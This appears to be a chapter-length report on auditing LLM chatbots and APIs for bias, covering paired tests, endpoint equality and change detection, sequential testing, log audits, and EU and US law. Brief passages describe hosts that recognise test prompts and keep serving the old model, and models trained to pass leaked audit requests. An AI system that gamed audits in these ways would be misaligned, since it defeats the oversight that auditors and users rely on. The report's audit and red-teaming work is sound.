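Some changes are unintended by the company. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16 percent of requests to one model at their peak. In the same year, rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X three times.

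Newer models are not always less biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined characters invented by five generations of OpenAI models. Bias linked to names, ethnicity and sexual orientation fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

### Rerunning the same requests

The simplest method is to send the same paired requests again on a schedule and after every known change. The auditor must have stored the requests, the settings, the raw answers and the version name the API returned with each answer. The auditor then subtracts the old gap from the new one to find how much it has changed.

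The same judge model has to mark both the stored answers and the new ones. If the provider has retired the old judge, the auditor should have the new judge mark both sets. Otherwise, a stricter judge could lower the scores even if the chatbot hasn't got worse.

With 1,000 paired complaints and the invented variances used earlier, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smallest change the test would probably detect is 5.6 points. Sending each complaint ten times under each name on both dates lowers that minimum to 1.8 points.

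Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran one audit three times over 13 months. Facchini gave language models a startup's pitch with the founder's name and university, then asked them whether to invest and how much. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could still be accessed the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and a host had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service the audit used.

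When the audit was repeated, GPT-4.1 still offered more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua than to founders from less prestigious universities, but the difference had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The repeat used identical prompts and requested the same dated version of the model. However, the 2025 records do not include the version name that the API returned, so the cause of the change is uncertain.

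Every model in all three rounds favoured the elite universities, including the replacements for the retired models. The size of the preference varied, and in one replacement it affected whether the model invested rather than how much. The old audit would therefore have predicted the direction of the bias but not its size. Facchini chose this preference partly because it is large, and a smaller gap between names might persist less reliably. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but did not give the promised notice in either of the two cases Facchini could check.

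A fixed set of requests also becomes less useful over time, because customers start asking about new services and a developer who gets hold of the requests can train a model to answer them well. The auditor should keep the set private, add a fresh sample of requests to each audit and report the results for the fixed set and the new sample separately.

### Testing whether two endpoints match

An endpoint is the address a program uses to reach a particular model on a particular host. Two endpoints with the same model name may give different answers, for instance because one host has compressed the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a general test of whether two endpoints, or one endpoint on two dates, produce the same distribution of answers.

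The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own computer, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. A program compares every two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token or character. The distance between the endpoints is

average matches within the reference + average matches within the endpoint − 2 × average matches between them.

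If answers from the same source match in 12 places on average and answers from different sources match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources produce the same distribution, the distance should be close to zero. A permutation test estimates how often chance would give a distance this large.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a model that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical mark). Gao and colleagues also tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the work with any host before publishing it.

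Later work found that the test can miss changes and wrongly flag honest hosts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) repeated it on compressed versions of smaller models, and the test's chance of detecting the compression stayed below 20 percent. Running the same model on different software could also produce a large distance. *AgentProv* reports that hosts' own system prompts can cause false positives too, so it compares a model's choice of tools instead of its text.

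A dishonest host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. It first adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, such as a different temperature, and then counts the answers that are still unlikely. It flags a host only if this count exceeds what honest hosts with a range of settings would produce. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent.

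When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the main substitutes in 33 to 100 percent of simulated audits, depending on the model and type of request. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected them in the settings where the researchers compared the methods. The new method detected an older Qwen release from the developer's own platform in 42 percent of audits with short answers and fixed settings. But it never detected that release when requests used the host's default settings. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't audit Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

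The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found one selling "GPT-5" whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. Because resellers switch models without warning, the paper recommends sending test questions daily or every few thousand requests.

An endpoint that fails an equality test may still treat Emma and Amina alike, because the test detects any difference in the text. A failed test is therefore a reason to rerun the paired audit.

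### Watching for silent changes

Cheap tests can run between full audits. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely next tokens. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, and compared the average log probabilities over one 24-hour window with those over the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, the test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

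The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in models with published weights, and none were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, and some may be false alarms, though the researchers set a strict threshold. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned the necessary probabilities.

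Chauvin and colleagues (2026) needed only the text of a model's answers to detect changes to the model. They looked for prompts on which two words were almost exactly tied as the most likely first word, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes gave one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them. If the model has not changed, three answers to one of these prompts will all start with the same word a quarter of the time by chance, but the probability of this happening on five independent prompts is about one in a thousand.

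The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, mostly with five such prompts, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public record confirmed one of them, in which the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Neither method shows what changed or whom it affected, and a host that recognised the test messages could keep answering them with the old model.

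### Looking at the data repeatedly

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditing should continue throughout a system's life. Tests before release can't predict how users and data will change, and competition pushes companies to release models quickly. They propose treating fairness as a constraint, such as a maximum gap, and continually estimating the risk that the system violates it.

Their proposal depends on people agreeing on the constraint. They recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk of reoffending for both groups. More frequent monitoring would not have settled which definition of fairness to use.

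Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An auditor who tests an even system with new data every month, at a threshold of 0.05, has a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result in a year. Adding each batch to the earlier data lowers the chance of a false alarm, but it is still about 19 percent after ten tests of the combined data.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this with a test based on an imaginary gambler. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets on each new pair of results before seeing it:

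new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ · (Emma's score − Amina's score)].

Scores run from 0 to 1, and λ is the stake. A positive stake is a bet that Emma will do better, and a negative stake is a bet that Amina will. If the two groups have the same average, the bets are fair and wealth should not grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair, stop as soon as wealth reaches 20 and report a gap, while keeping the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate.

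In the earlier résumé example, the decision favoured Emma in 40 pairs and Amina in 20. With a constant stake of 0.2, wealth would end at 1.2⁴⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 17. This is just short of the 20 needed, although McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.01. The betting test is more demanding because it lets the auditor stop at any time. A stake of 0.3 would have ended at about 29, but the auditor has to choose each stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that sets each stake from earlier results.

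Their method still works if the model or its users change during the audit. In that case, reaching 20 is evidence that a gap existed at some point, though a later update may have closed it. An auditor may also want to know whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 3 points, rather than zero. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) provides stopping rules for this, but reports that the evidence stays ambiguous when the true gap is close to the tolerance.

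### Auditing logs of real traffic

Logs record what real customers asked and what the whole product did, including refusals and failed searches. But in the logs, Emma and Amina no longer send the same complaint, so their results may differ because their cases do.

Suppose the shop refunds 80 percent of strong claims and 20 percent of weak ones in English, but 70 and 10 percent in Arabic. If half the English claims and two thirds of the Arabic ones are strong, both groups get refunds 50 percent of the time. Comparing overall rates would miss the 10-percentage-point gap between customers with equally strong claims.

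Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, demonstrate the remedy on an invented log of 6,000 loan accounts. An AI agent guesses each account holder's gender from their name and proposes adverse actions, such as freezing the account. It proposes them for 36.9 percent of the accounts it labels as women's and 31.2 percent of those it labels as men's. The audit sorts the accounts into ten bands of repayment risk, subtracts the men's rate from the women's within each band, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of accounts. This gives a gap of 6.0 percentage points between women's and men's accounts of similar risk.

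The researchers planted this bias, so the exercise shows that the audit can find such a fault, but not whether real lenders have it. In a real log, the risk score might itself be biased. If it overstated women's risk, comparing people with equal scores would hide that part of the unfairness. The audit also can't establish whether the agent used its guess about gender or something correlated with it, and it covers only what the system's designers chose to record.

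### When group membership is unknown

Most logs don't record ethnicity or religion, so auditors often infer them from names or addresses. Wrong guesses put some people in the wrong group, which usually makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. Suppose a chatbot handles 90 percent of one group's complaints correctly and 80 percent of the other's. The groups are the same size, and the inferred labels are right 85 percent of the time for both. The measured success rate is then 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 80 = 88.5 percent for customers labelled as the first group and 81.5 percent for those labelled as the second, so the audit finds a gap of 7 points instead of 10.

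The loss is much greater when one group is small, because many of the people labelled as members actually belong to the larger group. For a true gap of 10 points, the measured gap would be:

| Smaller group's share of customers | Labels 85% accurate | Labels 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 points | 9.0 points |
| 10% | 3.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 2% | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |

If a and b are the shares of people in two labelled groups who are labelled correctly, the measured gap between the groups is (a + b − 1) times the true one. An auditor who knows a and b, perhaps from a voluntary survey of some customers, can divide the measured gap by that factor. The correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how the chatbot treats people. It fails if, for example, the chatbot responds to distinctive names and the auditor's labels come from the same names.

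In the loan example, the agent guessed gender and acted on the guess, so the guessed gender is the right label for finding the bias. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend checking results by true gender as well. The agent guessed wrong for 902 accounts, and 314 of those received an adverse action. The book's code counts all 314 as harmed by the wrong guess, which is probably far too many. The 314 are 35 percent of the mislabelled accounts, a rate between those for the two inferred groups, so most would probably have received an adverse action anyway. Women whom the agent took for men would, on average, have benefited from the mistake.

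### Which configuration to monitor

An audit of one model may not apply to the same company's other models. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six companies on 18 behaviours, many of them forms of flattery rather than gaps between groups. One was false balance, or presenting two sides as equally well supported when the evidence favours one. On a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.23 and its larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.34. The larger model did better than all three Anthropic models in the comparison, although Meta had the worst average of any company.

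On most behaviours, the companies' averages differed about as much as one company's own models did, though on one behaviour they differed about twice as much. The study included only about three models per company, and each model answered each question once. Bosnjakovic concludes that auditors should test the specific configuration in use and treat the company's record only as a first guess.

Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models, because the preference for elite universities persisted from one model to the next. This is compatible with testing a specific configuration if auditors use the class audit to identify which gaps to look for and the configuration test to measure them.

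The shop's configuration includes the model version, system prompt, policy documents, search method, filter and settings. If the shop numbers each configuration and records the number with every conversation, an auditor can tell which configuration produced Amina's answer and rerun the paired test whenever the number changes.

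## Who audits which stage, with what access and under what rules

The shop can rerun its paired test whenever its configuration changes. But it can't examine the training data behind a rented model, and its customers can't make it run any test. Whether a stage is audited depends on who controls it and on what laws, contracts or professional standards require of that party.

### What four frameworks ask for

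In 2023, Mökander and colleagues proposed governance audits, which examine the company that designs and distributes a model, alongside the model and application audits described earlier. The three are meant to inform each other. If a model audit finds that a model responds badly to a dialect, for instance, the shop's auditor knows to test the chatbot with that dialect. The scheme covers what to audit, when and by which criteria, but deliberately leaves out who should audit and how to make sure anyone acts on the results.

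In 2024, the US standards agency NIST added a profile for generative AI to its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The profile lists harmful bias as one of twelve risks and suggests steps such as comparing a system's performance across groups. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) point out that NIST's general framework sets out what organisations should do but not how to implement it technically.

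Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the idea of assurance from accounting. An audit in their sense looks for faults in a finished system, while assurance also examines how people built it and can start before release. The assessor first works out who was responsible for what at each stage, then interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects. The assessor then rates the evidence using a rubric of good practice and recommends improvements in a final report.

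The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried the rubric on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. Because they ran both trials themselves, it is still unknown whether other assessors would reach the same ratings. It is also unknown how well the rubric suits open-ended text, since neither tool was a chatbot.

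Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), would require companies to gather information but not to reach any particular result, because fairness depends on context and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the contexts in which people will use it. A model's supplier, whether its developer or a host, would study how development choices affect fairness and would disclose who receives the model. Deployers would disclose facts about their users and any personalisation, and test their own products.

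| Framework | Data | Model | Components | Product | Monitoring | Limit on a group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers (2023) | No separate audit | Model audit before release | Part of the application audit | Application audit | Each audit's results feed the others | None |
| NIST profile (2024) | Check how well groups are represented | Test for bias | Reassess after adding retrieval or fine-tuning | Compare performance across groups | Continue after release | None |
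| Carnegie Mellon assurance (2026) | Inspect the data | Inspect the model and its test results | Part of the whole-system review | Interview users and affected people | Rate how the organisation does it | Rubric of good practice |
| Disclosure proposal (2025) | Study its effect on fairness | Disclose who receives it | Disclose personalisation | Deployer tests it | Deployer keeps testing | None, by design |

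Because these limits are missing, an employer could report that its tool's selection rate is 8 percentage points lower for applicants named Amina than for those named Emma, change nothing, and still have done what Raman and colleagues ask. They reply that publicity itself has an effect, and cite police forecasting systems that were suspended or changed after audits exposed racial disparities. But they concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held to account.

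A universal limit would not suit both bedtime stories and job interviews, and it would give companies a reason to look for a test that keeps them under it, a practice known as d-hacking. A deployer could avoid the first problem and reduce the second by declaring a limit for each use and fixing the measurement specification before testing.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes different duties depending on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software and credit-scoring systems among the high-risk uses. A chatbot that handles parcel complaints would not normally be high-risk, so the strictest duties apply more to the employer in the earlier examples than to the shop.

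Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must examine its training and test data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. The provider also has duties covering risk management, logging and human oversight. The Act sets no maximum for how much a system's outputs may differ between groups.

Companies were supposed to meet these duties from August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could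 therefore buy a CV-sorting tool that reached the market in November 2027 and use it for years before the duties applied.

According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the duties of providers of general-purpose models already apply and are not affected by the delay. One of these duties is to publish a summary of the training content, which gives outsiders some information about the data stage. But a list of sources may not show how much text in a given dialect a filter removed.

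The law covers components added by a deployer less well. Paul and Nandy describe a high-risk advice chatbot whose owner rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks. The share of invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent on a fixed set of 500 questions. The Act requires a new formal assessment after a "substantial modification", but they argue that replacing documents without changing the model's weights doesn't clearly count as one. Replacing documents could also open a gap between English and Arabic answers without triggering a reassessment. The separate duty to manage risks continuously still applies to high-risk systems, but the Act doesn't specify which changes should prompt a new test.

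EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health, which makes it hard to check whether a system treats different groups alike. The European Union already let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to find and correct bias. In 2026 it helped auditors by extending this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, which would include the shop's chatbot. The permission applies only if the check is strictly necessary and artificial or anonymised data would not be enough. The company must also restrict access to the data, record its reasons for using it and delete it afterwards. The permission does not oblige a company to check for bias.

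Another condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would stop the shop from giving customers' religions to an outside auditor. The auditor might instead write the analysis for the shop to run, and receive only the totals for each group. The auditor would then struggle to check those totals without seeing the records behind them.

Public bodies that enforce equality law have better access. They can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act through the national authority that supervises AI systems, which can request them from the provider or deployer. Academics and journalists don't have this right. These public bodies may get little documentation on hiring tools before December 2027, when the main duties to document them start.

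With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office alone supervises AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other deployers, including a shop that builds its own product on a model rented from another company.

### When a deployer alters the model

A company that rents a model and adds a system prompt usually remains a deployer. But a deployer that fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model can legally become a provider, as both Raman and colleagues and Paul and Nandy explain. Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, changing a system's purpose can have the same effect. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model.

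The original provider is then no longer responsible for that version, but it must still supply information and reasonable technical access unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and other parts must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what help they will give. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaking these obligations. The fines could give a small employer more leverage when it asks a large AI company for test results, though the main high-risk duties have not yet taken effect.

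Paul and Nandy argue that a deployer is responsible for documenting the data it controls, not the billions of web pages used to train someone else's model. It should check that the developer has published its summary of the training data, then document its own fine-tuning data and the documents its search can retrieve. For example, a shop that fine-tuned its chatbot on old complaints would have to record where the complaints came from and how staff had decided them.

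This division works less well for gaps caused by a combination of parts. In the earlier example, neither the policy search nor the token limit hurt Arabic speakers on its own, and the developer could have tested its model thoroughly without seeing the problem. The deployer chose the combination and is the only party that can test it before customers use it. A contract that assigns each company its own part can leave the combination untested. The deployer's contract should therefore cover access for joint tests as well as documents about each part.

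### Rules in the United States

At the end of 2025, the United States had no general duty to audit AI systems for bias. It had separate local, state and federal measures, several of which were due to change in 2026.

The measure closest to a mandatory audit was New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, using the ratio behind the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio. It applies to the hiring decision, not the model's training or components.

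Compliance was hard to observe. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. A missing audit didn't prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An employer whose recruiters read AI summaries before deciding could argue that the summaries fall outside the law, even if they change who gets an interview.

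Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess the effects of their systems each year. In 2025, legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026. California instead applied its existing employment law. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the ban on discrimination covers automated decisions and require employers to keep related records for four years. An employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a dispute, so employers have a reason to audit even though the regulations don't require it.

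Federal policy moved away from tests of group outcomes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal the statute on employment discrimination, so workers could still sue over a hiring tool that disproportionately rejected one group. But a federal agency was less likely to investigate the tool for them.

A second order, in July 2025, required federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It applied only to models sold to the government. Suppliers could show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and agencies were to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. An audit of political slant like the Princeton study would be relevant to this policy, but a test of refunds for Emma and Amina would not.

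### What developers test themselves

Without a general duty, much of the published testing of models comes from their developers. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary promises from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to test their models before release. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten of these developers' reports: five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. They counted 23 evaluations related to social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks.

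Seventeen of the 23 were built at least partly around hostile users, attempts to provoke bias or openly harmful material such as hate speech. Most people who ask a chatbot for a reference letter aren't trying to do harm or provoke bias. A model can pass a BBQ question about whether Nancy or Donald is bad at maths by answering that it can't tell, but still produce stereotypes in response to an ordinary request. When asked for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, a model wrote about John helping Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico.

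One such story proves little, since any struggling student in a story needs a name. An auditor can see the pattern only by requesting hundreds of stories and counting who plays each part. Shieh and Monroe-White note that automatic scores for toxicity or sentiment are calculated for one output at a time, so they miss this kind of difference.

Only Anthropic's reports tested decisions about people, such as law school admissions. In one of Anthropic's two tests, a language model wrote the scenarios, and "yes" was always the favourable answer. Several companies relied on other companies' software. Anthropic used conversations that an OpenAI tool had labelled for toxicity, Meta used text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI used a benchmark scored by Google's toxicity classifier. A fault in one classifier could affect reports from more than one company.

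The review covers documents from 2024 or earlier, and some of its examples of missed harm come from a study that both reviewers took part in. Deciding whether an evaluation is hostile "to some extent" also takes judgment, so another reader might reach a number other than 17. The general criticism is still convincing, because a test with hostile prompts can't measure how a system treats people who ask for ordinary help.

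The GPT-5.6 system card, one of OpenAI's later reports, comes closer to normal use with its test of users' names. But the GPT-6 Astra card has no bias chapter in the same place, so a customer choosing between these models could not use the two cards to compare how much their outputs differ between groups.

### The dispute over access

Outside auditors ask for logs, version records and weights in addition to a company's summary, because with outputs alone they may be able to establish that Amina gets worse answers but not why. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between outside auditors, who may lack access to important information, and internal auditors, who may have conflicts of interest.

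Outside auditors also want legal protection. A company can close an auditor's account or threaten to sue if automated tests break its terms of use. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which AI companies would promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules. The promise would protect researchers from the company that made it, but not necessarily from liability under other laws.

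Companies have reasons to refuse auditors some kinds of access. Chat logs contain details of illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and the writers may still be recognisable after their names are removed. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copy. Publishing a filter's exact settings helps people evade it, and a competitor could learn from a system prompt or a search method. Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure can do harm by exposing sensitive information or by demanding too much effort for too little benefit.

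Companies have strong reasons to withhold model weights, but an audit of gaps between groups rarely needs them. An auditor mainly needs a stable version to test, permission to send many paired requests, and a record of how each component handled them. The auditor writes the requests, so the records contain no customer conversations. A company can provide all of this while protecting its weights, so security is a poor reason to refuse access altogether.

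Access to real logs is a harder problem, since only the logs show what customers ask. The company could let an auditor work on the company's computers under a confidentiality agreement and take away only totals. Accountants routinely examine confidential records on similar terms. The public then has to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters more.

Definitions of independence vary. Kim and colleagues call an assessor a "third party" if they are outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. New York City's law rules out auditors who helped build or use the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or seller, but the employer can still choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has an incentive to go easy on the client. An audit report should therefore state who chose the auditor,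 who paid, who set the questions and whether the company could block publication. Training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage, so a professional title offers little assurance.

### Making audits cheaper

Audits need many requests and many hours of reading, which small deployers rarely have the resources for. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues tested whether AI agents could take over part of the work. The team included staff from eBay and Microsoft and drew on 15 meetings with people who audit shopping systems.

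In this design, one agent suggests questions that might cause a fault. The human auditor chooses or rewrites a question and decides how to continue the conversation. A second agent marks possible faults in the transcript, a third drafts a report, and the auditor checks their work. A fourth groups the finished reports for the company's staff, who decide what to act on. The company also sees the attempts that didn't produce a fault, which it needs to calculate how often faults occur.

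Seventy-one auditors tested a shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents. With the agents' help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But auditors often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change, and the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. The agents and the shopping assistant ran on models from the Gemini 2.5 family, so they may have shared blind spots.

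The result concerns finding faults, not measuring gaps between groups. One suggested attack compares requests that differ only in a fact about the user, but a higher success rate doesn't mean the agents estimate such differences accurately. The assistant was also a simple one that the researchers had built for the study. Four practitioners who reviewed the records wanted to know how much the auditors had covered and whether an attack would still work after a repair. They also thought the agents themselves needed testing.

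Paul and Nandy automated more of the work by turning their reading of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems into 43 checks that software runs before each release and while a product is in use. The automated audit of the advice chatbot took 18 hours of labour, compared with 72 for a manual audit by legal and engineering experts, and reproduced all eight of the manual audit's findings. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing what the software had flagged, so the time saved came mostly from having software collect the evidence. The software also reproduced all four manual findings on a second system, which wrote marketing text.

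One check for gaps between groups is a paired test that varies a detail such as the user's age, income or nationality and measures eight features of the answer, including how cautious it sounds and how many figures it gives. Across 500 requests to the advice chatbot, three features varied significantly with the user's details after correction for multiple tests. The largest differences were in how the chatbot framed risk and how strong its recommendations were. Someone still has to decide whether the more cautious advice was worse.

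A system passes this check if no feature differs significantly, so a company could pass by sending too few requests to detect a gap. Requiring an equivalence test would largely prevent this.

For resistance to attacks, Paul and Nandy use a declared limit instead:

required pass rate = max(minimum for the field, documented rate − permitted drop).

If the provider has documented a rate of 95 percent and permits a drop of 3 points, and the minimum for the field is 90 percent, the system must reach 92 percent. The software records every number with its source, so an outsider can challenge the choice. A deployer could declare a maximum gap between groups in the same way, as long as the law or a regulator stopped it from choosing a limit so loose that any system would pass.

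The evidence for the time saving comes from tests on two systems, run by the people who wrote the software. The checks found everything the experts had found manually, but the paper reports neither a false-alarm rate nor how long the 43 checks took to write. It also assumes that the high-risk duties would begin in August 2026, but they have been postponed until December 2027. Deployers have until then to find out whether such checks work on hiring tools, where a missed gap can mean someone loses an interview.
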